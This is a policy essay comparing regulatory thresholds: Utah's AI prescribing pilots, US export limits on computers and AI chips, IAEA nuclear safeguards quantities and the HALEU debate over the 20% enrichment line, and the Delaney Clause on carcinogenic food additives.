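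Utah tightened one pilot while it was running. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to enter its second phase. The state now requires 250 in each group of medications, so a good record with one kind of drug no longer counts towards another. It also removed two drugs from the approved list. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had called for the pilot's immediate suspension, and objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

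Every prescription in these pilots still carries the name of a licensed physician, who may never have seen it. Naming a physician gives patients someone to hold responsible, but unlike the hiring manager's approval, it does not exempt the company from oversight. The company must also have insurance or funds to cover harm caused by the AI. The arrangement may conflict with federal law, which Utah cannot waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might count as a medical device that needs federal approval.

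Utah can extend an agreement twice, by 12 months each time. By October 2029 at the latest, the state will have to change its prescribing rules or let Nolla's exemption lapse.

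## American export limits on computing power since the 1980s

The United States limited exports of computing power decades before the European Union chose 10^25 operations for its AI Act. Since the 1980s, American companies have needed a licence to sell the fastest computers to countries such as the Soviet Union and China, because computers that forecast the weather can also help design nuclear weapons. These limits apply to speed, in operations per second, while thresholds in AI laws are based on the total operations in a training run. As ordinary computers got faster, officials raised the main export limit from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 190 billion in 2002, and then switched to a different measure.

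### From a list of machines to a number

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly every computer bound for a communist country. By then manufacturers worldwide were selling millions of personal computers, too many to track. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these, including the IBM PC-XT, according to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a US government-funded Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart.

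Supercomputers remained under export controls. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers, agreed to control exports of the ten or so fastest models by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

An exporter calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, without running any software. The formula multiplied the number of operations a processor could perform each second by a factor that depended on the length, in bits, of the numbers it worked on. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds of an operation. A processor that could perform 300 million operations a second on 32-bit numbers therefore had a rating of 200 MTOPS, just over the 1991 limit.

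In 1996 President Bill Clinton's administration sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to close allies in tier 1 needed no licence, while sales to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya were almost impossible. Most of the argument was about tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace most of the changes:

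| Announced | Limit for sensitive countries |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

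The limit grew by an average factor of about 1.9 a year over the period to 2002, but unevenly. It stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, and then the civilian limit rose 27-fold in two and a half years. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

### A lower and an upper bound

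Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for choosing the threshold. They argued that export limits make sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, some hostile countries have the skills to use them, and exporting governments can control the machines.

The last of these conditions sets the lower bound, which is the speed of the fastest computers that governments can no longer control or the fastest that the target countries already have, whichever is greater. Governments find a computer harder to control if it is small, if many dealers sell it, or if a buyer can easily add processors. The study assumed that a new model became uncontrollable two years after its launch. Setting the limit below the lower bound burdens exporters without keeping any more computing power from the target countries.

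The upper bound comes from military needs. The researchers asked people who worked on weapons design, radar and similar problems for the smallest computer that could do the job, and looked up its MTOPS. The upper bound is the MTOPS required by the least demanding important use that still needs more than the lower bound, because a higher limit would remove controls on the computers that use needs.

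In mid-1995 the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS. Above it, the first group of important uses started at about 7,000 and included developing sonar-type acoustic sensors and processing radar images. A second group, starting at about 10,000, included military weather forecasts at 45-kilometre resolution, whereas a workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global forecast at 120-kilometre resolution.

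| MTOPS | 1995 | 1996 (forecast) | 1997 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 4,200 | 4,800 | 7,600 |
| Upper bound | 7,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Room for a limit | 2,800 | 2,200 | 2,400 |

A limit of 5,000 would have passed the test in 1995, but 7,000 was better because very few military uses fell between the two and the higher limit would last longer. By 1997 that limit would also be too low, and the government would have to stop trying to control the first group of uses and raise the limit towards 10,000. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, at which point export controls could no longer cover either group. The computing needed for a given task also tends to fall as programmers find better methods, so the gap between the two bounds narrows unless new and more demanding uses appear.

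The limit at the time of the study was 1,500, far below the lower bound. The Clinton administration drew on the study when it raised the civilian limit to 7,000 in January 1996. The administration did not follow the study's advice to review the limit at least once a year, and the civilian limit was still 7,000 in mid-1999.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, questioned how uncontrollable these computers were. In 1998 testimony summarised in GAO's *Export Controls*, it concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals there. This doesn't refute the lower bound, because buyers could also get American machines through dealers or build them from American parts. But it does mean that whether a computer was "uncontrollable"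 depended partly on what the United States had already allowed its own companies to sell.

### Ten days' notice

Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian or military. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress responded that November with the defence authorisation act for 1998, which required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of the departments of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within 10 days, the company needed a licence.

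The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for notices, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover which comparable computers were available from other countries, all the military uses of computers up to the new threshold, and the effect of those uses on national security. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

Most sales went ahead as before. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 of these computers for export to tier 3 countries, and only 141 (3.4%) required a licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999).

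### Desktop computers near the limit

Ordinary commercial computers had been approaching the limits for years. When Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him for higher limits because the company's workstations now exceeded them. By October 1999, desktop computers were exceeding them too. Motorola's G4 chip, which Apple used in its Power Mac, was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, and AMD's Athlon at 2,130. Both were above the level that Congress had written into law less than two years earlier, and Apple made an advertisement in which tanks surrounded its computer. Clinton had announced a higher level in July, but it had not yet taken effect because the waiting period had not ended.

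Small servers were also crossing the higher limit for civilian buyers, 7,000 MTOPS. One Intel Pentium III Xeon processor was rated at 1,283 MTOPS, and each additional one in the same machine added 1,100, so a server with eight reached 8,983 MTOPS.

### Why clusters defeated the measure

The government applied the limit to each machine separately, but a buyer could link many small machines into a cluster. In August 2000, when the limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS, the fastest mass-market processors were rated at 3,000 to 4,000. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts. By simple addition, that takes 20 processors of 3,500 MTOPS, each rated at an eighth of the limit. GAO called the system ineffective. A limit of 70,000 would not have helped for long, since buyers could always add more machines.

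But a cluster could not always replace a supercomputer. Goodman and colleagues describe a test in which 16 IBM workstations of about 40 MTOPS each ran a weather model. Their combined rating was 640 MTOPS, but they were four times slower than a Cray supercomputer using one 500-MTOPS processor. Each part of a weather model needs constant updates from its neighbours, so the workstations spent much of their time exchanging data. Clusters did well at code-breaking, which divides more easily into separate jobs. The study found that clusters could adequately handle about two-thirds of the military research and development programmes it examined.

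Government departments disagreed about how much clusters of linked computers weakened the controls. A Defense Department analysis concluded in 2001 that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine, but the State Department told GAO in 2002 that clusters had made the fastest computers impossible to control. MTOPS could not be used to settle the question because the formula left out most of what determines how well processors work together, such as the time they need to fetch data from memory. Experts had found that even a single machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

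### Limits that followed the products

By 2000 officials were basing each new limit on what manufacturers were about to sell. They expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. According to GAO, the 1998 sequel to *Building on the Basics* included 172 military uses run on computers up to this speed. Clinton's report to Congress covered 22 such uses and did not assess how access to these computers would affect American security.

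In January 2002 President George W. Bush's administration raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. It expected that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available within months, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such a server. The forecast came from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not done its own formal study of foreign supply.

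Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The administration was applying only half of the two-bound test, and it relied on an industry forecast for that half. It had also raised its limit ahead of its allies, whose limit under the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, was still 28,000.

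In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) made this change, which the Wassenaar countries had agreed to the previous December. The new formula counts trillions of floating-point operations per second on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once, were typical of traditional supercomputers. At the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a vector machine could perform about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary one 2.5 trillion.

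The new measure was easier to calculate and better at separating specialised machines from common ones, but the threshold was still as hard to choose. In its 2006 review, GAO could not establish why officials had chosen 0.75. Of the 29 computers they had licensed since 2002 with extensive conditions on their use, 28 would no longer need a licence. In December 2009 the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the limit again, but the President did not report the change to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

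### The 40-bit limit on encryption

For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits allow about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 university computers to test roughly 100 billion keys an hour and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Trying every 40-bit key had become so cheap that American companies were selling foreign customers software a student could break. Goldberg's network would have needed about 80 years to try every 56-bit key, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in less than three days with a purpose-built machine. Lewis writes in *H200*, a critique of American export controls, that American companies were also losing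 ground to foreign rivals until the government lifted the restrictions. In January 2000 the government dropped the key-length limits for most commercial products.

### AI chips and total processing performance

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it both had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

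The first limit uses a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, slightly over the limit. It also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same TPP but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It also made the H800, a Chinese version of its newer H100. The H800 had more than three times the permitted TPP but needed no licence because its links were slow enough.

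The limit on the speed of links between chips was a reasonable response to the old problem of clusters, since AI developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. But the H800's links, at 400 gigabytes a second, were still fast enough for DeepSeek to train its V3 model on about 2,000 of the chips.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test for links and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine, it added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters could use a faster procedure for chips in a band below these limits, which started at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400.

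| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Density | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule, and it was just below even the lower band. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that chip designers made compliant versions of their chips by disabling data links or some processing cores. The H20 was slow at calculation but had fast links and very fast memory, which made it good at running trained models.

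The government then began to decide product by product. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and in July it said it would grant those licences. In December President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip with a TPP of about 15,800, if the government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau wrote this policy into its rules. Chips above the 2023 limits still needed a licence, but if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the Bureau would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. As in 2000, officials had set a limit slightly above the products that companies wanted to sell. AMD's MI325X, for example, had a TPP of about 20,900.

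### General-purpose processors

The AI chip limits are also starting to cover processors that officials probably never meant to control. Designers of general-purpose processors, which run ordinary software, have added circuits that multiply large grids of numbers, the main calculation in AI. After analysing more than 900 chips, CSET identified three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip that might require a full licence for export to China, and 13 Intel server processors that appeared to qualify for the faster procedure.

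For example, a processor might have 64 cores, each able to perform 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 3 billion cycles a second it performs about 393 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 393 × 8, or about 3,100, which is inside the lower band. If its maker calculated TPP from a slower base speed of 2 billion cycles a second, the result would be about 2,100 and the processor might need no licence. CSET found that the Bureau had not told companies which speed to use.

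A manufacturer could also disable the new circuits in the versions it sells to China. CSET expects American companies to do this quickly, but warns that Chinese customers may still switch to domestic processors because they fear losing access later. It recommends that the Bureau decide whether to exempt general-purpose processors, and give clearer instructions if it continues to control them.

### Whether the controls bought time

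Goodman and colleagues considered the Cold War computer controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of hostile countries covertly obtaining and using Western high-performance computers. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, also conclude that CoCom worked, although they describe extensive smuggling and weak enforcement. In the early 1980s, for example, a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools that helped make its submarines quieter.

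McLoughlin and Fergusson see evidence of CoCom's impact in the poor state of Soviet technology after the Eastern Bloc collapsed. But Galeev and Sastry give reasons to think the Soviet Union would have struggled even without controls. Its agencies competed for Western machines, so a truck factory, a military plant and the state tourism company might all be trying to get the same IBM computer. It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag came from the controls and how much from this kind of waste.

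Lewis argues that the later controls mostly lagged behind the market. Officials had to keep raising the limits as chips improved, buyers could combine weaker chips, and the restrictions encouraged China to build its own industry. GAO's reports support the first two points. They give less support to the claim that foreign competition left the government no choice, because American companies and their partners dominated the market for the faster machines.

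Both views are plausible if they apply to different periods. A government can keep track of a few dozen supercomputers that cost millions of dollars each, but not of processors that companies sell by the million. Even in the 1990s, a well-chosen limit could provide a short delay. By the 1995 estimates, a limit of 7,000 MTOPS would have protected the first group of military uses for about two years. The delay is useful if the country uses it to stay ahead, which is why Goodman and colleagues also wanted American researchers to get new computers well before their foreign counterparts.

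Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, which gives the AI chip rules one advantage over the limits of the 1990s. Enforcement is still a problem. Galeev and Sastry cite researchers who say the Bureau does not know where exported AI chips are, and they note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may already have made millions of controlled chips for China's Huawei.

An upper bound is also harder to find for AI chips. In 1995, a particular radar or weather program needed a single machine of a certain speed. AI developers expect to use many chips together, and seven H20s have more total processing performance (TPP) than one H200. A limit on each chip can make a Chinese developer buy more chips, use more electricity and spend more effort connecting them, but no particular TPP separates possible military uses from impossible ones.

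## Nuclear safeguards quantities and the 20% enrichment line

Officials repeatedly raised the export limits on computers, but the main numbers in nuclear safeguards have stayed the same since at least 1980. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched once uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 20% of it. The physical properties of these materials never change, which is the obvious reason for both quantities to last, but critics have argued for decades that both are too high.

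### Significant quantities and detection times

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections. The standard inspection agreement aims for "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, according to NTI's *IAEA Safeguards*. The IAEA needed numbers to plan around this qualitative standard, and an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

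The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material lost in processing. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that it is not the minimum needed to build a bomb, though people often mistake it for that.

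The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn diverted nuclear material into metal weapon parts, and uses this "conversion time" to decide how quickly it must detect a diversion. It assumes the country has already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
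| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | Same as for the metal | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either, in used reactor fuel | Same as for the metal | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The quantity mainly determines how thorough an inspection has to be, and the conversion time mainly determines how often inspectors need to come. If two otherwise similar countries store the same weight of uranium, the one with highly enriched uranium can expect more frequent checks.

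Neither number determines what is legal. A country that secretly takes 2 kilograms of plutonium from a civilian plant breaks its safeguards agreement, just as one that takes 8 kilograms does.

### What changes at 20%

The 20% line affects a country's treatment much more abruptly. The IAEA classes uranium at or above 20% as "direct use" material and anything below it as "indirect use". Many designers of new reactors want fuel enriched to 19.75%, so a comparison between 100 kilograms of that fuel and 100 kilograms at exactly 20% shows how much depends on the last quarter of a percentage point:

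| 100 kg of uranium in oxide form | At 19.75% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 content | 19.75 kg | 20 kg |
| Share of a significant quantity | 26% | 80% |
| Estimated conversion time | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Effective kilograms | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The last row uses another IAEA measure, the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 20% gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 effective kilograms. Unlike the share of a significant quantity, which triples at the 20% line, this measure rises smoothly. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, applied it to the 100 kilograms of 20% uranium that Iran then held, to show how misleading it can be to convert a stockpile into a number of bombs using significant quantities alone.

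The percentage is also a poor guide to how close a country is to weapons-grade uranium, which is usually enriched to about 90%. Nonproliferation specialists commonly estimate that a country that has reached 20% has already done about nine-tenths of the enrichment work. Most of the work comes early because natural uranium contains only about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000. If all 7 are kept, 965 other atoms have to be removed to reach 20%, but only about 27 more to reach 90%.

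Enriching uranium to just under 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, but the IAEA puts this material in the same category as ordinary reactor fuel, which is usually enriched to between 3% and 5%.

### The case for a smaller significant quantity

In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to an eighth of their existing values. Police had recently seized kilograms of stolen Russian nuclear material, and plants that handled plutonium for civilian use were reporting large gaps in their accounts. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, who set out the group's case in a 1995 report, called the IAEA's values "outdated, technically erroneous, and even dangerous". They also worried that journalists and policymakers used the values to judge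 whether a country or a terrorist group had enough material for a bomb.

The IAEA kept its values. The critics get some support from the US Department of Energy, which uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Moore attributes the difference to assumptions about the adversary. Plutonium has the same properties for both organisations, so each number must depend on a decision about how skilled a weapon-maker to plan for, as well as on physics.

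The IAEA's definition seems to favour the critics. If the number is meant to mark the amount of material for which a weapon "cannot be excluded", it should be based on what a capable country could do, because a weapon can't be ruled out just because a less capable country would need more material. The best defence of the present values is that they are planning figures, and that inspectors can investigate smaller discrepancies they find.

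Cost is a more likely reason for the lack of change. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require the IAEA, which is already short of money, to do about twice as many inspections. The estimate is rough because inspection frequency depends more directly on conversion times, but a smaller quantity would certainly mean more work. It would also make the agency's goals harder to meet at plants that process tonnes of material as liquids and powders, where a small percentage error in measurement can exceed a significant quantity.

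### Reactor fuel just below the line

The dispute over the 20% line concerns high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10% and 20%. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that the practical limit for weapons is below 20%, and that the present line depends on an assumption that is no longer true.

The 20% line has been traced to 1954, when the US Atomic Energy Commission was deciding what fuel to export for research reactors. The Commission concluded from studies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that uranium enriched to less than 10% was not usable in weapons in any quantity, and that uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% was of "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. It therefore allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, as long as the amounts stayed small.

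The original rule limited both enrichment and quantity. After a new study in the mid-1960s, the Commission wrote domestic security rules that exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20%. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted 20% in its physical protection rule in 1979. The reasons for dropping the quantity limit are still classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest some likely ones. Hardly anyone used HALEU outside research reactors, each of which held too little to matter, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry representatives who advised the Commission also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, a much more attractive material for a bomb, so HALEU would have added little to the risk.

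Plutonium-fuelled reactors never became common, but HALEU is now moving into commercial use. Many new reactor designs each need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of it. Designers favour 19.75% enrichment because more uranium-235 makes a reactor easier to design, but fuel above the 20% line would face much stricter controls. Nvidia similarly designed its H20 chip to fall just under an American export limit. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's lobbying organisation, asked the government to make more than 100 tonnes of HALEU a year available by the late 2020s.

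Kemp and colleagues want weapons experts to reassess the risks and an independent body to check their work. On present evidence, they would limit the enrichment of power-reactor fuel to somewhere below 10% to 12%. If reactors use more highly enriched fuel, Kemp and colleagues would protect large amounts of it as Category I material, for which security must prevent theft. HALEU is currently at most Category II, for which the aim is to detect theft early.

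### Replies from industry and government

The American Nuclear Society (2024) disagreed, replying that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It considered a weapon made from such fuel very difficult to engineer, and impossible with some fuel types. It also objected that Kemp and colleagues had recommended a new limit before the review they were asking for had taken place, and said any change should come through international agreement.

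The 60-year record is good evidence about small reactors under inspection. Kemp and colleagues are worried about commercial reactors with many times as much fuel, and the record is much weaker evidence about those. The point about international agreement is harder to answer. If the United States alone adopted a 10% line, its reactor companies would face stricter rules than their foreign competitors, and other countries could keep treating 19.75% fuel as low-enriched.

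The society was especially critical of the article's claim that countries with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb". This disagreement about timing follows from the one about classification. The IAEA estimates that a country would need 3 to 12 months to turn uranium enriched below 20% into weapon parts, because it assumes the country would process the uranium further. If HALEU is directly usable in a weapon, as Kemp and colleagues believe, it belongs with the materials whose conversion times the IAEA gives in days or weeks.

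The government replied in January 2025 through Jill Hruby, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025), she noted that both sides of the dispute had recommended that the NNSA evaluate the risks. She said the agency already did so regularly and was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. It is unclear whether that report went ahead.

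Moving the line would now put more money at risk. The Department of Energy has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity in the United States, according to GAO. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from the agency's nonproliferation office, advertises that the office's work gives American companies an edge over foreign competitors. Helping companies build in safeguards from the start is sensible, but it also gives the office a stake in the success of reactors whose fuel it may have to reassess. Kemp and colleagues had this kind of conflict in mind when they asked for an independent check.

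The clearest regulatory response so far keeps the 20% line and strengthens the security requirements for material below it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed that sites with Category II material should detect theft promptly, rather than just early, and should delay anyone trying to steal it in bulk. The existing requirements date from 1979. After the September 2001 attacks, the Commission ordered extra security at fuel facilities with Category I and Category III material but developed no measures specifically for Category II, because only non-power reactors held such quantities at the time. It dealt with those reactors individually.

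The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes most of the same proposal as a dangerous relaxation of security at power plants, but calls the stronger protection for HALEU a "bright spot". Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, works for the group.

### Why the numbers have lasted

These numbers don't need revising every year because the physics behind them doesn't change. A kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a given weapon-maker now as it was in 1977, while developers may need only a tenth as much compute to reach the same AI capability after a single year. But if the significant quantity was several times too high when the IAEA adopted it, it is still several times too high. A given quantity may also be dangerous in more people's hands now because, as Kemp and colleagues point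 out, information and software useful for weapon design have spread around the world.

Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material and measure its enrichment, whereas regulators applying an AI threshold may have to rely on a company's account of how it trained a model, or guess what a person would have achieved without the model's help. Being measurable makes the nuclear limits practical to enforce, but limits of 4 kilograms of plutonium or 12% enrichment would be equally practical.

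The significant quantity has probably also lasted because it places few direct demands on the countries it concerns. They have to declare and account for their material whether or not they hold 8 kilograms of plutonium, so they gain little by campaigning for a higher number. A lower number would mean larger contributions to the IAEA and more inspections. The 20% line, by contrast, affects security costs, export prospects and which reactors companies can sell. Companies have so far avoided those costs by keeping enrichment just below the line.

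Getting many countries to agree is a bigger obstacle to changing the 20% line than to changing the significant quantity. The IAEA's glossary has no legal status, and the standard agreement does not specify 8 or 25 kilograms, so the IAEA could adopt new planning values without renegotiating every agreement, though its members would still have to fund the change. The 20% definition appears in the Model Additional Protocol, the template for agreements that give inspectors wider access, and in national laws such as 22 U.S.C. § 6324. Changing it everywhere would take years of negotiation.

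The IAEA has also changed how it uses the significant quantity without changing the number. Under criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995, it set the same inspection goals for similar facilities in every country. Since the early 2000s, it has increasingly designed a separate approach for each country, based on factors such as the country's nuclear industry and record of cooperation. When the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no undeclared material or activities, it can inspect some facilities less intensively. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* notes that the detection goals are unchanged but no longer apply everywhere.

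Outsiders also have more trouble judging whether the IAEA meets its remaining goals. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA's yearly safeguards report no longer shows how often inspectors achieve their quantity and timeliness goals. A numerical goal can stay in use for a long time if missing it has few visible consequences.

One test of whether a line has lasted on its merits is whether officials would choose it again today. They would almost certainly define the significant quantity as a weight again, but the Department of Energy's 4-kilogram figure suggests they might choose a smaller one. The 20% line was defensible while HALEU was scarce, but it went out of date because people found a new use for the material. Reactors now on order need tonnes of it, so officials setting a line today would have little reason to ignore quantity.

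Regulators could take quantity into account again without changing the definition of highly enriched uranium. In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) proposes a separate quantity limit for HALEU, above which a site would need the strictest security. Small research reactors could then keep their present rules, as they could under the 1954 policy, while the operator of a power reactor with tonnes of 19.75% fuel would have to guard it like weapons material.

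## Two absolute limits that technology reached: carcinogens in food and the 14-day embryo rule

The 20% enrichment line went out of date when reactor companies found a new use for uranium just below it. Legislators wrote two other limits, on cancer-causing food additives and on research with human embryos, as absolute rules when they restricted almost no one. Nobody knows whether such a limit is in the right place, or whether people will keep to it, until technology reaches it. The food rule began to restrict more people as chemists and toxicologists found more and more substances that it covered. The embryo rule came within reach in 2016, when embryologists learned to keep embryos alive for almost as long as the law allowed.

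### A ban on any additive that causes cancer

In 1958 the US Congress required proof that a food additive was safe before companies could use it. Representative James Delaney secured an extra clause, under which no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". A 1960 law applied almost the same words to colourings. The Delaney Clause specifies no dose or level of risk, so once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that an additive causes cancer in rats, it must refuse approval, however little people eat.

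Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, identifies two assumptions behind the ban: few additives would turn out to cause cancer, and those few were a serious threat to public health. In 1960, Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, added a scientific reason, telling Congress that no one knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. If all this was true, the ban would do little harm and might save lives. In the clause's first three decades, the FDA relied on it only four times to keep a substance out of food.

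### How better detection tightened the ban

In the mid-1950s, chemists usually reported any pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. New methods of separating mixtures soon made their tests more than a thousand times as sensitive, and Merrill quotes an FDA scientist who described measurements in parts per trillion as "not uncommon". One part per trillion is a 50,000th of the old detection limit. By 1985, some methods worked at parts per quadrillion (Hutt, 1985, *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation*). FDA researchers who tested 120 foods between 1980 and 1982 found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels that chemists would probably have missed in 1955.

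Suppose a plastic bottle releases a microgram of some chemical into half a litre of juice, a concentration of 2 parts per billion. A chemist in 1960 would probably not have detected it, but one in 1985 could have measured it. The chemical might then count as an additive, and if large doses gave rats tumours, the clause would forbid it, even though neither the juice nor the wording of the ban had changed.

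Congress wrote this dependence on measurement into one part of the law. In 1962 it allowed farmers to give carcinogenic drugs to livestock as long as approved tests found "no residue" in the meat. Tests for DES, a growth hormone, could detect 100 parts per billion in 1958 and 1 part per billion or less by 1979. Meat with 50 parts per billion would have passed the 1958 test and failed the 1979 one.

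Meanwhile, toxicologists were testing more chemicals with more sensitive methods. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the leading case on the clause, a cosmetics trade association pointed out that scientists had known of only four human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 they knew of 37, as well as more than 500 animal carcinogens, including vitamins C and D.

The FDA found ways to avoid applying the clause to every trace of a carcinogen. In 1979 a court said the agency could ignore a chemical that moved from a bottle into a drink in negligible amounts. When chemists found a carcinogenic impurity in the dye Green No. 5, at less than 3 parts per million, the FDA approved the dye anyway because it had not caused cancer in tests as a whole product. Another court upheld that decision in 1984. But neither argument helped when the additive itself caused cancer.

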